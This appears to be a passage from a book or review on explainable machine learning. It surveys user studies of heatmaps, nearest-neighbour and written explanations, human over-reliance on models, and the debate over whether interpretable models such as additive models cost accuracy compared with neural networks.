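Explanations can help more when they better match the question people have to answer. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020), 100 participants had to say which of two partly covered versions of a photograph a network would classify more confidently. Some saw ordinary heatmaps. Others saw a diagram showing several small regions, each sufficient for a confident classification, and how far confidence fell when the researchers removed a patch from one of them. Those who saw the diagram gave significantly more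 correct answers. This is unsurprising, since the diagram showed the effects of covering parts of the image and the questions were about those effects, but an ordinary heatmap is supposed to convey much the same information.

### Neighbours against heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heatmaps with examples directly. They showed 320 lay participants a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class, judged by the network's embedding. Half the participants worked with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and half with photographs of dog breeds. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

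| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and heatmap from an unrelated program | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and three neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The unrelated program highlights the main object in a photograph without using any information from the classifier. It serves as a kind of placebo, and on ImageNet it did about as well as Grad-CAM.

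Nearest-neighbour explanations ranked first on ImageNet but nearly last on dogs, partly because of what participants already knew. If the network calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, three pictures of lorikeets show that the plumage is different. If it confuses two similar breeds of dog, someone who doesn't know dogs will take three pictures of the wrong breed as confirmation.

The choice of test images also contributed. About two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool the network. A participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs. With so many wrong labels, anything that makes participants more likely to accept a label lowers their score. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, participants shown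 neighbours scored highest on dogs as well, with 82.9%. They did better than an automatic rule that accepted labels above a set confidence (81.1%). Participants shown heatmaps, or confidence scores alone, did worse than the rule.

Neighbours also did better than Grad-CAM, by 76.7% to 68.0%, in a smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers. This is weak evidence about experts, because the two groups had only five and six people, and their expertise was in networks rather than in dogs or birds.

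In all these tests, the neighbours may have helped mainly by showing people what a lorikeet looks like, rather than by explaining the network. A field guide would do the same without reflecting how any model works.

### Whether people like examples

When asked to choose between explanations, people often prefer examples from the training data. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues collected 4,970 answers from 455 people, who saw two explanations of a network's output at a time and picked the one they thought was better. When one of the two showed similar training cases, people chose it 89.6% of the time for images, 84.8% for heart traces and 70.9% for speech recordings. For short texts, they preferred LIME, which highlights words.

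The figure for heart traces is a reason for caution about the others. Jeyakumar and colleagues expected the average participant to be unable to read the traces, so they supplied the correct diagnosis in the attention-check questions. Participants still overwhelmingly preferred examples. Their preference therefore shows which explanation looked better to people who mostly could not have judged the diagnosis themselves.

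The preference can reverse when an explanation has to justify a decision about someone. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues against using past cases as explanations, partly because of two experiments that compared four styles of written explanation. In one, by Reuben Binns and colleagues, case-based explanations made decisions seem less appropriate, the process less fair, and loan decisions less deserved. The effect appeared mainly when participants could compare several styles. Counterfactual explanations consistently did better.

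In the other experiment, by Dodge and colleagues, people judged predictions that defendants would reoffend. One participant objected that the model had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, little more than half of whom had reoffended. The invented lender would invite the same complaint at k = 5, where it would have to write that three of the five most similar borrowers had defaulted. The complaint is reasonable. If a case-based explanation shows that a decision is weakly supported, a low fairness rating may count in the explanation's favour.

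Kenny and colleagues tested whether highlighting the matching regions of a photograph and its neighbour changes people's judgement. They asked 163 people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that a network's label was correct. The network had misclassified all 24 images of interest, which were split into two sets of 12. Each participant saw one set with a highlighted region and the other with the neighbour but without highlighting.

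The paper's first significant result compares highlighted images in one set (average rating 1.93) with highlighted images in the other (1.77). Because the two sets contain different photographs, the difference is weak evidence about the effect of highlighting. A more relevant result is that highlighting raised the average rating of four ambiguous images from 2.83 to 3.04. One of these showed a pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". But the researchers picked out the ambiguous images after seeing the ratings, and they used a one-tailed test, which gave p = 0.036. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

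Kenny and colleagues interpret the change as better calibration, because there really were lemons on the pie. One could equally describe it as a small increase in agreement with labels that the dataset counts as wrong. Deciding between these interpretations would require knowing whether highlighting also raises ratings for plainly wrong labels, and whether it raises them for correct ones.

### Explanations in sentences

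*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an AI system's answer separately from the effect of its explanation. In the experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either written text or a heatmap. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence. Seeing the explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate (48.8%).

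The results were very different for questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty people, 20 in each group, answered ten questions with help from a system that was right about six of them:

| Shown to participants | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
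| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations improved results in both columns that matter, so people weren't simply agreeing more. This was also the only group to beat the system's own 60%, probably because readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself. Müller cites a 2023 review by Fok and Weld that similarly suggested explanations help only as far as they let people verify the output. Even so, participants failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers, and each group had only 20 people.

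A second experiment, with 100 people, found the opposite trend on the visual puzzles. Participants who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the system's probabilities. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and the two groups had help from different AI systems, so the format may not have caused the difference.

Other recent results are less encouraging than those for the LSAT. Sun compared written explanations of a system's verdict, written explanations of its uncertainty, and no explanation. People in both explanation groups said they used the explanations in their decisions, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people who received no explanation.

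In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from a system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants still followed the advice more often when they could see that the sources agreed, and seeing disagreement didn't make them more careful. Written explanations made participants agree more often with both right and wrong advice, which improved their accuracy on average because most of the advice was right.

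### Reducing over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong. Professionals can do this too, as well as lay people working online for a small fee. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Bussone and colleagues in which primary care physicians diagnosed balance disorders with a computer's help. Those who received a fuller explanation relied on the system too much, even though they knew it could be wrong.

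One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. In one of the experiments on flats, participants estimated every price before learning that there would be a model. Those who later saw its coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who saw a black box. Making early estimates may have led them to look properly at each flat. It may also have helped that, when they made their final estimate, they had their own earlier figure in front of them rather than a guess at the model's output.

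Mishra and colleagues discuss a broader family of such designs, called cognitive forcing, which make it harder to accept advice without thinking. These designs reduce over-reliance but take more effort to use, so a loan officer with 60 files to review might soon look for ways around them.

Warnings about unusual cases are easier for people to use. The message about bedrooms and bathrooms worked without anyone having to understand the model, and a lender could generate similar messages automatically. For the customer with an income of 4 and a debt of 4, the officer's screen could show a warning that the lender has never dealt with anyone similar. This would probably be more useful than a list of the customer's three nearest neighbours.

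A lender could also let the model decide only when it is confident. Cohen and colleagues applied this rule to the answers already collected on the visual puzzles, using the system's answer when its two highest probabilities were far enough apart and the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the participants' own decisions, but nobody has yet worked under the rule. The rule also depends on the system's probabilities being low when it is likely to be wrong, which a lender would have to check.

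### Whether one kind of explanation is best

These experiments don't support a general ranking of examples, coefficients and heatmaps. The study of flats compared coefficients with a black box, not with neighbours. The comparisons of neighbours with heatmaps used photographs, sounds and heart traces, which people don't explain with coefficients. Binns and colleagues came closest to the lender's problem by comparing several styles of explanation for loan decisions, but they measured how fair the decisions seemed, not whether anyone made better decisions.

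Coefficients help people predict a simple model's output. Neighbours are better than heatmaps for checking a photograph's label, provided that the reader can tell the categories apart. None of the three has consistently helped people catch errors, and Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no added benefit from explanations once people had the model's prediction.

Expertise affects how well people use explanations, but not always in the same way. People who know the subject can see when an example doesn't fit, but medical training did not prevent the physicians' over-reliance. Mishra and colleagues also cite work on clinical imaging in which more detailed output helped less experienced readers most. Müller found only limited evidence on how the effects of heatmaps differ between people.

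The results for photographs are a poor guide for the lender, because an officer can't see from an applicant's file whether they will default, whereas anyone who knows birds can see that a picture isn't a lorikeet. Neighbours would therefore give the officer less to check than they gave the participants who looked at birds. The lender could test this by giving its officers old applications, with and without explanations, and comparing their decisions with whether the applicants defaulted. It would know this only for the loans it had granted, so the test could not include the people it had refused.

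## Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Since explanations have not consistently helped people catch a model's errors, the lender may prefer the model that makes the fewest. Many people assume that this is the deep network, and that a lender who insists on an interpretable model will make more wrong decisions.

### What is being traded

Lipton calls his three senses of transparency simulatability (a person can work through the whole calculation), decomposability (each part has a meaning) and algorithmic transparency (we understand the training procedure). How the three classifiers do depends on their size as well as their type:

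| | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | With a few files and features | Yes, if the features have meanings | Yes, since training only stores the files |
| Logistic regression | With a few features | Yes, if the features have meanings, though correlated features and suppressors complicate them | Yes, since a suitable penalty guarantees a unique best solution |
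| Deep network | Only if it is tiny | Rarely | No comparable guarantee |

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, assign each method to one main sense. They put nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency, logistic regression under decomposability, and decision trees, which reach an outcome through a series of simple questions, under simulatability. This is reasonable for models of typical size, but the invented lender's nearest-neighbour vote is also simulatable, because anyone can work it out by hand.

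Textbooks and surveys often draw the trade-off as a chart, with accuracy on one axis and interpretability on the other. Linear models and simple rules are at the interpretable end, and deep networks at the accurate end. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticises a 2016 version from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had no data behind it and no units on either axis. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* prints a similar chart, with a note that the chart assumes complex problems and that simple models can compete on simpler ones.

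Accuracy can be measured as the share of cases a model gets right, but interpretability has no unit that works for every kind of model. Billa and colleagues count the nonzero coefficients in a linear model and the nodes in a tree, but they decline to compare the two counts because nobody knows how many coefficients are as hard to read as one node. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* used a user study with five algorithms and four datasets. This measures interpretability by people's responses, so the result could change with different participants. The chart ranks models by type alone, so a credit model with 10,000 coefficients would rank as more interpretable than the lender's network of 13 numbers.

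### The case for a trade-off

The theoretical argument is short. If the lender changes its network's output weights from 1.5, -1 and -3 to 1.5, -1.5 and 0, the log-odds become 1.5 × income - 1.5 × debt, which is the logistic model. Networks can therefore do everything that logistic models can, and much else. If F is the wider class of models and S is a smaller class inside it, then

lowest error in F ≤ lowest error in S

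where the error is the share of all future cases that a model gets wrong. This is certainly true, but it concerns the best model in each class, and the lender gets only the model that training finds.

With little data, a wider choice of models can lead to a worse one. Suppose that 60% of customers repay in every district, and that the lender has five old loans from each. The rule "approve everyone" is right 60% of the time. A finer rule that follows the majority outcome in each district could also end up approving everyone. But in 32% of districts, most of the five old loans will have defaulted by chance, and the finer rule will refuse everyone there. On average, it is right only 54% of the time.

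| Share who repay in every district | Misleading majority with 5 old loans | Misleading majority with 101 old loans |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 2% |
| 95% | 0.1% | Almost never |

The finer rule stops reducing accuracy when the lender has more loans or outcomes are less noisy. It improves accuracy if people in some districts mostly default. So restricting the choice to simple models should reduce accuracy most when there is plenty of data, little noise and a complicated pattern.

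The argument also assumes fixed data, but people can improve the data after inspecting a model. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy records, some more than a century old. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But the power company's engineers could read a logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem. This improved the predictions significantly, though Rudin gives no figure. A team could also clean its data with the help of a readable model and then train a network on it, although in New York the most accurate models at the end were still simple ones.

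### Forests and single trees

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma". In the late 1970s he had studied delays in criminal trials and shown a decision tree to a group of Colorado judges. One of its branches separated a certain District N, where cases took longer. On the way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people there were dragging their feet. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He gave the opposite grades, an F and an A+, to random forests, in which perhaps 100 trees, each built with some randomness, vote on the outcome. These are some of his error rates, in per cent:

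| Data | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Leo Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works, which is roughly what people do when they apply SHAP to a network.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman judged simple models by weak examples. His trees came from CART, a 1984 program that chooses each tree's questions by rules of thumb and can miss better trees. Modern programs can find accurate small trees within minutes. Rudin also thinks Breiman counted little besides CART trees and linear models as simple.

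The measurements by Billa and colleagues give little support to the first point. They compared ordinary decision trees with trees from GOSDT, a program that searches for the best small tree. GOSDT's trees were smaller but slightly less accurate, and took about a hundred times as long to train.

The second point is much stronger. In a linear model, a score has to rise or fall with age at a constant rate, whereas the risk that someone reoffends falls with age and then levels off. An additive model allows this by replacing each coefficient with a curve:

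log-odds = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt)

A scorecard with bands is a coarse model of this kind. For the lender, one suitable choice of curves is

score = income - debt - 2 × max(0, debt - 0.3)

with approval at zero or above. This model makes the same decision as the network for every possible applicant, though its scores differ, and the lender could draw both curves on a postcard. No logistic regression on income and debt could do the same, because the network's approval boundary bends at a debt of 0.3.

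Rudin's most relevant evidence for a lender comes from a contest FICO held in 2018. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that black boxes did no better than interpretable models on those data.

Another of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that requires more than 130 factors and that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. An algorithm that Rudin helped to develop produced a model with similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this result doesn't show that such a simple model can match a well-trained network.

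### Many good models

Rudin also has a theoretical argument for expecting such results, based on Rashomon sets. Breiman took the name from a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. For a tolerance ε, the set contains every model f with

error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

The argument runs as follows:

1. When outcomes are noisy, no model can predict them very well, and many models do about equally well.
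2. The Rashomon set is then large, and probably contains whole neighbourhoods of similar models.
3. Simple models can often imitate complicated ones closely, as a smooth curve can follow a slightly wavy one.
4. So a large enough neighbourhood probably contains a simple model, which is nearly as accurate as the best.

The lender's eight loans show the effect on a small scale, although here the set of accurate models is large because there are few loans, not because the loans are noisy. A logistic model without a constant classifies all eight correctly if its income coefficient is positive and its debt coefficient is negative and less than 1.5 times as large in magnitude. This wide range includes the coefficients 1 and -1, which give the rule "approve if income is at least as high as debt".

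The third step is the weakest. A large Rashomon set doesn't help if no simple model comes close to the good complicated ones. Finding the simple model can also be computationally hard, as Rudin accepts. Even when one is found, it can be up to ε less accurate than the best model. If ε is one percentage point, a lender with 100,000 applicants a year could make 1,000 more mistakes.

Breiman's table fits the argument fairly well. The forest's advantage was small on the diabetes data, where it was wrong about a quarter of the time, and large on the letters data, where it was nearly always right. The glass data are an exception. The forest made many errors there but still had a large advantage, perhaps because noise was not the main cause of the errors.

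Breiman had used the same fact to show that models with nearly the same error can differ in which features appear to matter. A statistician who wants to predict something from the best five of 30 features has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and usually many of them have nearly the same error. So the noise that makes it likely that an accurate, readable model exists probably also makes it less likely that the features it uses are the real causes of default.

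### The size of the gaps

Billa and colleagues tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tables of real data. Seven of the methods were classifiers, which they compared on 79 of the tables. An additive model called the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) did slightly better than the rest, and naive Bayes did clearly worse. The other five, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, had no consistent ranking. The researchers couldn't use properties of the data, such as the number of cases or how far the classes overlapped, to predict which method would do best. The methods for predicting quantities rather than categories did have a clear ranking, with linear models near the bottom. Because every method in the study was interpretable, the results can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable method over one that isn't.

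Testing whether interpretability reduces accuracy requires comparing interpretable and opaque models in the same test. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data, which still allows for an average gap in accuracy.

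Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, report the size of the gaps on four collections with 386 datasets in all. These are average accuracies in per cent:

| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| Additive model (EBM) | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
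| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Network trained on each dataset (RealMLP) | 84.6 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| Network trained in advance (TabICLv2) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

With every dataset weighted equally, logistic regression is about 5.4 percentage points behind RealMLP and 8.5 behind TabICLv2, a successor to the network on which KernelICL is based. The additive model, which can fit curves, is only 0.4 points behind RealMLP and 1.1 behind CatBoost, but 3.5 behind TabICLv2. So most of logistic regression's gap comes from its restriction to straight lines. Until networks like TabICLv2 arrived, a lender who chose an additive model lost very little accuracy on average.

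Eisenberg and colleagues trained every model on at most 1,600 cases, which probably lowered the accuracy of the models that benefit most from large datasets. In a benchmark of this size, nobody studies each table and prepares its features by hand, as a scorecard's designer would. Rudin's claim concerns data with meaningful features after such preparation, so the gap for logistic regression may be larger here than it would be with careful preparation. Even so, Rudin's statement that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems looks too strong now.

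The averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and reach 1 for a perfect model. On a table of 1,000 credit customers, logistic regression scored 0.701, an ordinary network 0.693 and boosted trees 0.716. On Covertype, with 581,012 cases and several classes, the same three models scored 0.476, 0.870 and 0.942. A single decision tree scored 0.844 on Covertype, so a different interpretable model closes much of the gap.

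*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither method consistently performed better. Networks tended to do better on datasets with more cases and more features, though this advantage shrank over time. Researchers who publish such comparisons may favour their own method, which would bias the review too. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an earlier finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. If that means 90% of the improvement over guessing, and a complex model cuts errors from 30% to 10%, a simple one would cut them to 12%. That difference might be acceptable to a lender but not to a hospital.

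### Images, sound and language

Networks are clearly the most accurate when the inputs are pixels, sound waves or text. Breiman listed speech and image recognition among the problems for which the usual statistical models were obviously unsuitable. On the handwritten digits he used, a network designed for the task had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 17.1% for a single decision tree.

A single pixel reveals little about what an image shows. Moving a cat slightly to the left in a photograph changes nearly every pixel, but the photograph still shows a cat, so a fixed coefficient for each pixel is of little use. Comparing raw images is not much better. Yadav and Chaudhuri found that neighbours in a network's first layer matched its predictions far less often than neighbours in its last layer. The network has to build useful features before anyone can add them up or compare them.

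Rudin offers another explanation, that these problems are not noisy. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes. This explanation fits language less well than photographs. Many different words can follow the first half of a sentence, so predicting the next word is a very noisy problem, yet deep networks are the most accurate models there too. Whether each input means something on its own seems to matter at least as much as noise.

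Rudin argues that even image classifiers don't have to be black boxes, and cites prototype networks that were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. Kenny and colleagues were less positive about the accuracy of prototype networks. Whatever their accuracy, these networks still rely on an opaque network to determine which cases are alike, as KernelICL does.

### Designs meant to avoid the choice

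Additive models get more accurate when they include terms for pairs of features, such as f₃(income, debt), which a lender can draw as a contour map. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a model of this type that ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on TALENT. They also found that the additive structure was an advantage when the test cases differed systematically from the training cases, as they might for a lender after a recession.

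Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the maps in such models, though they can be drawn, are often too irregular for anyone to check against what experts know. Koike's alternative allows only one smooth bump for each pair of features. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with them. A user who wants more accuracy can add more bumps, but then has more to inspect.

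TICL³, the method that Eisenberg and colleagues published in October 2026, gives each applicant a separate linear formula. It works in four steps:

1. TabICLv2 produces a prediction and an embedding for every old case.
2. A linear model learns to imitate those predictions across the whole table.
3. For a new applicant, the method finds the 400 old cases with the most similar embeddings and fits a second linear model to the first one's errors on them.
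4. The sum of the two linear models makes the decision, and each feature's contribution is its coefficient times its difference from the average.

TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, but it beat CatBoost on 266 of the 386 datasets. KernelICL, which shows old cases instead of coefficients, was about 2.4 points behind TabICLv2 in the same tests. TICL³'s contributions add up exactly to the score it uses, so they are faithful in a way that LIME's weights for a network are not.

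They don't show how the network chose the 400 cases or why the coefficients came out as they did. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that even a feature with a coefficient of zero may have affected the decision by changing which cases the method used. The formula may also change when the applicant's details change, so an applicant who followed it could be refused again, as could one who followed the loan network's gradient.

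Eisenberg and colleagues also tested whether the coefficients identify the features that determine the outcome, using artificial data for which they knew the answer. TICL³ identified those features with an average F1 score of 0.54. LIME, applied post hoc to the opaque TabICLv2, averaged 0.71. The researchers do not treat the two as direct competitors, because LIME's scores do not produce predictions. Still, someone who wants to learn about the world from a model could do better here with a post-hoc explanation of the black box.

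Elhadri and colleagues take a third approach in XNNTab. They train an ordinary network, use a sparse autoencoder to split its last embedding into internal features, and base the decision on a weighted sum of those features. They then use another program to search for a rule that describes the cases in which each feature is most active. One rule from income data is "aged 20 or under and working 24 hours a week or less". XNNTab scored 0.700 on the credit data, about the same as logistic regression, and 0.878 on Covertype, slightly above the ordinary network.

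The explanations are longer than this example suggests. A credit decision involved 19 internal features on average, and a Covertype decision involved 115. The rules are also post-hoc descriptions of these features. The rule about young part-time workers covers only 43% of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and for some features the program found no rule. The model adds up the activations, not the rules, so Elhadri and colleagues go too far in calling it "fully interpretable".

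### Accuracy first in medicine

Where an interpretable model is less accurate than an opaque one, someone has to decide whether interpretability or accuracy matters more. London argues for accuracy by comparing diagnostic models to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and nobody is yet sure how lithium steadies mood, but doctors relied on evidence that both drugs worked. London sees no reason to hold a diagnostic model to a stricter standard if it has passed equally careful tests, and thinks a hospital that chose a less accurate model because doctors could understand it would be accepting avoidable mistakes.

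Grote (2023) objects to the comparison with drugs, arguing that claims about a model's performance do not carry over to new settings as well as the results of randomised drug trials do. Rudin describes how John Zech and colleagues noticed that a network reading X-rays was picking up the word "portable", which appeared in the images and indicated the type of machine. A hospital with different machines could get much worse results from the network, whereas aspirin would work the same way there. London's supporters can answer that each hospital should test the model on its own patients and keep testing it. That would catch a general fall in accuracy, but it might take years to reveal errors about rare kinds of patient, such as the four children in Koh and Liang's diabetes data.

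Accuracy in a test can also differ from accuracy in use, because people make mistakes when they enter data. In Rudin's example, clerks get 1% of COMPAS's entries wrong. With 130 entries per form, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. The short rules need only three entries, so 3% of forms would contain an error, and a defendant could check every entry. A doctor or judge may also have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this, which they could see at once in a model with three rules.

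None of these replies shows that a readable model is better when it is much less accurate. Nor does London's argument give a reason to prefer an opaque model to a readable one that is at least as accurate. Rudin has proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The lender could do this by training an additive model on its own loans and publishing both models' error rates.
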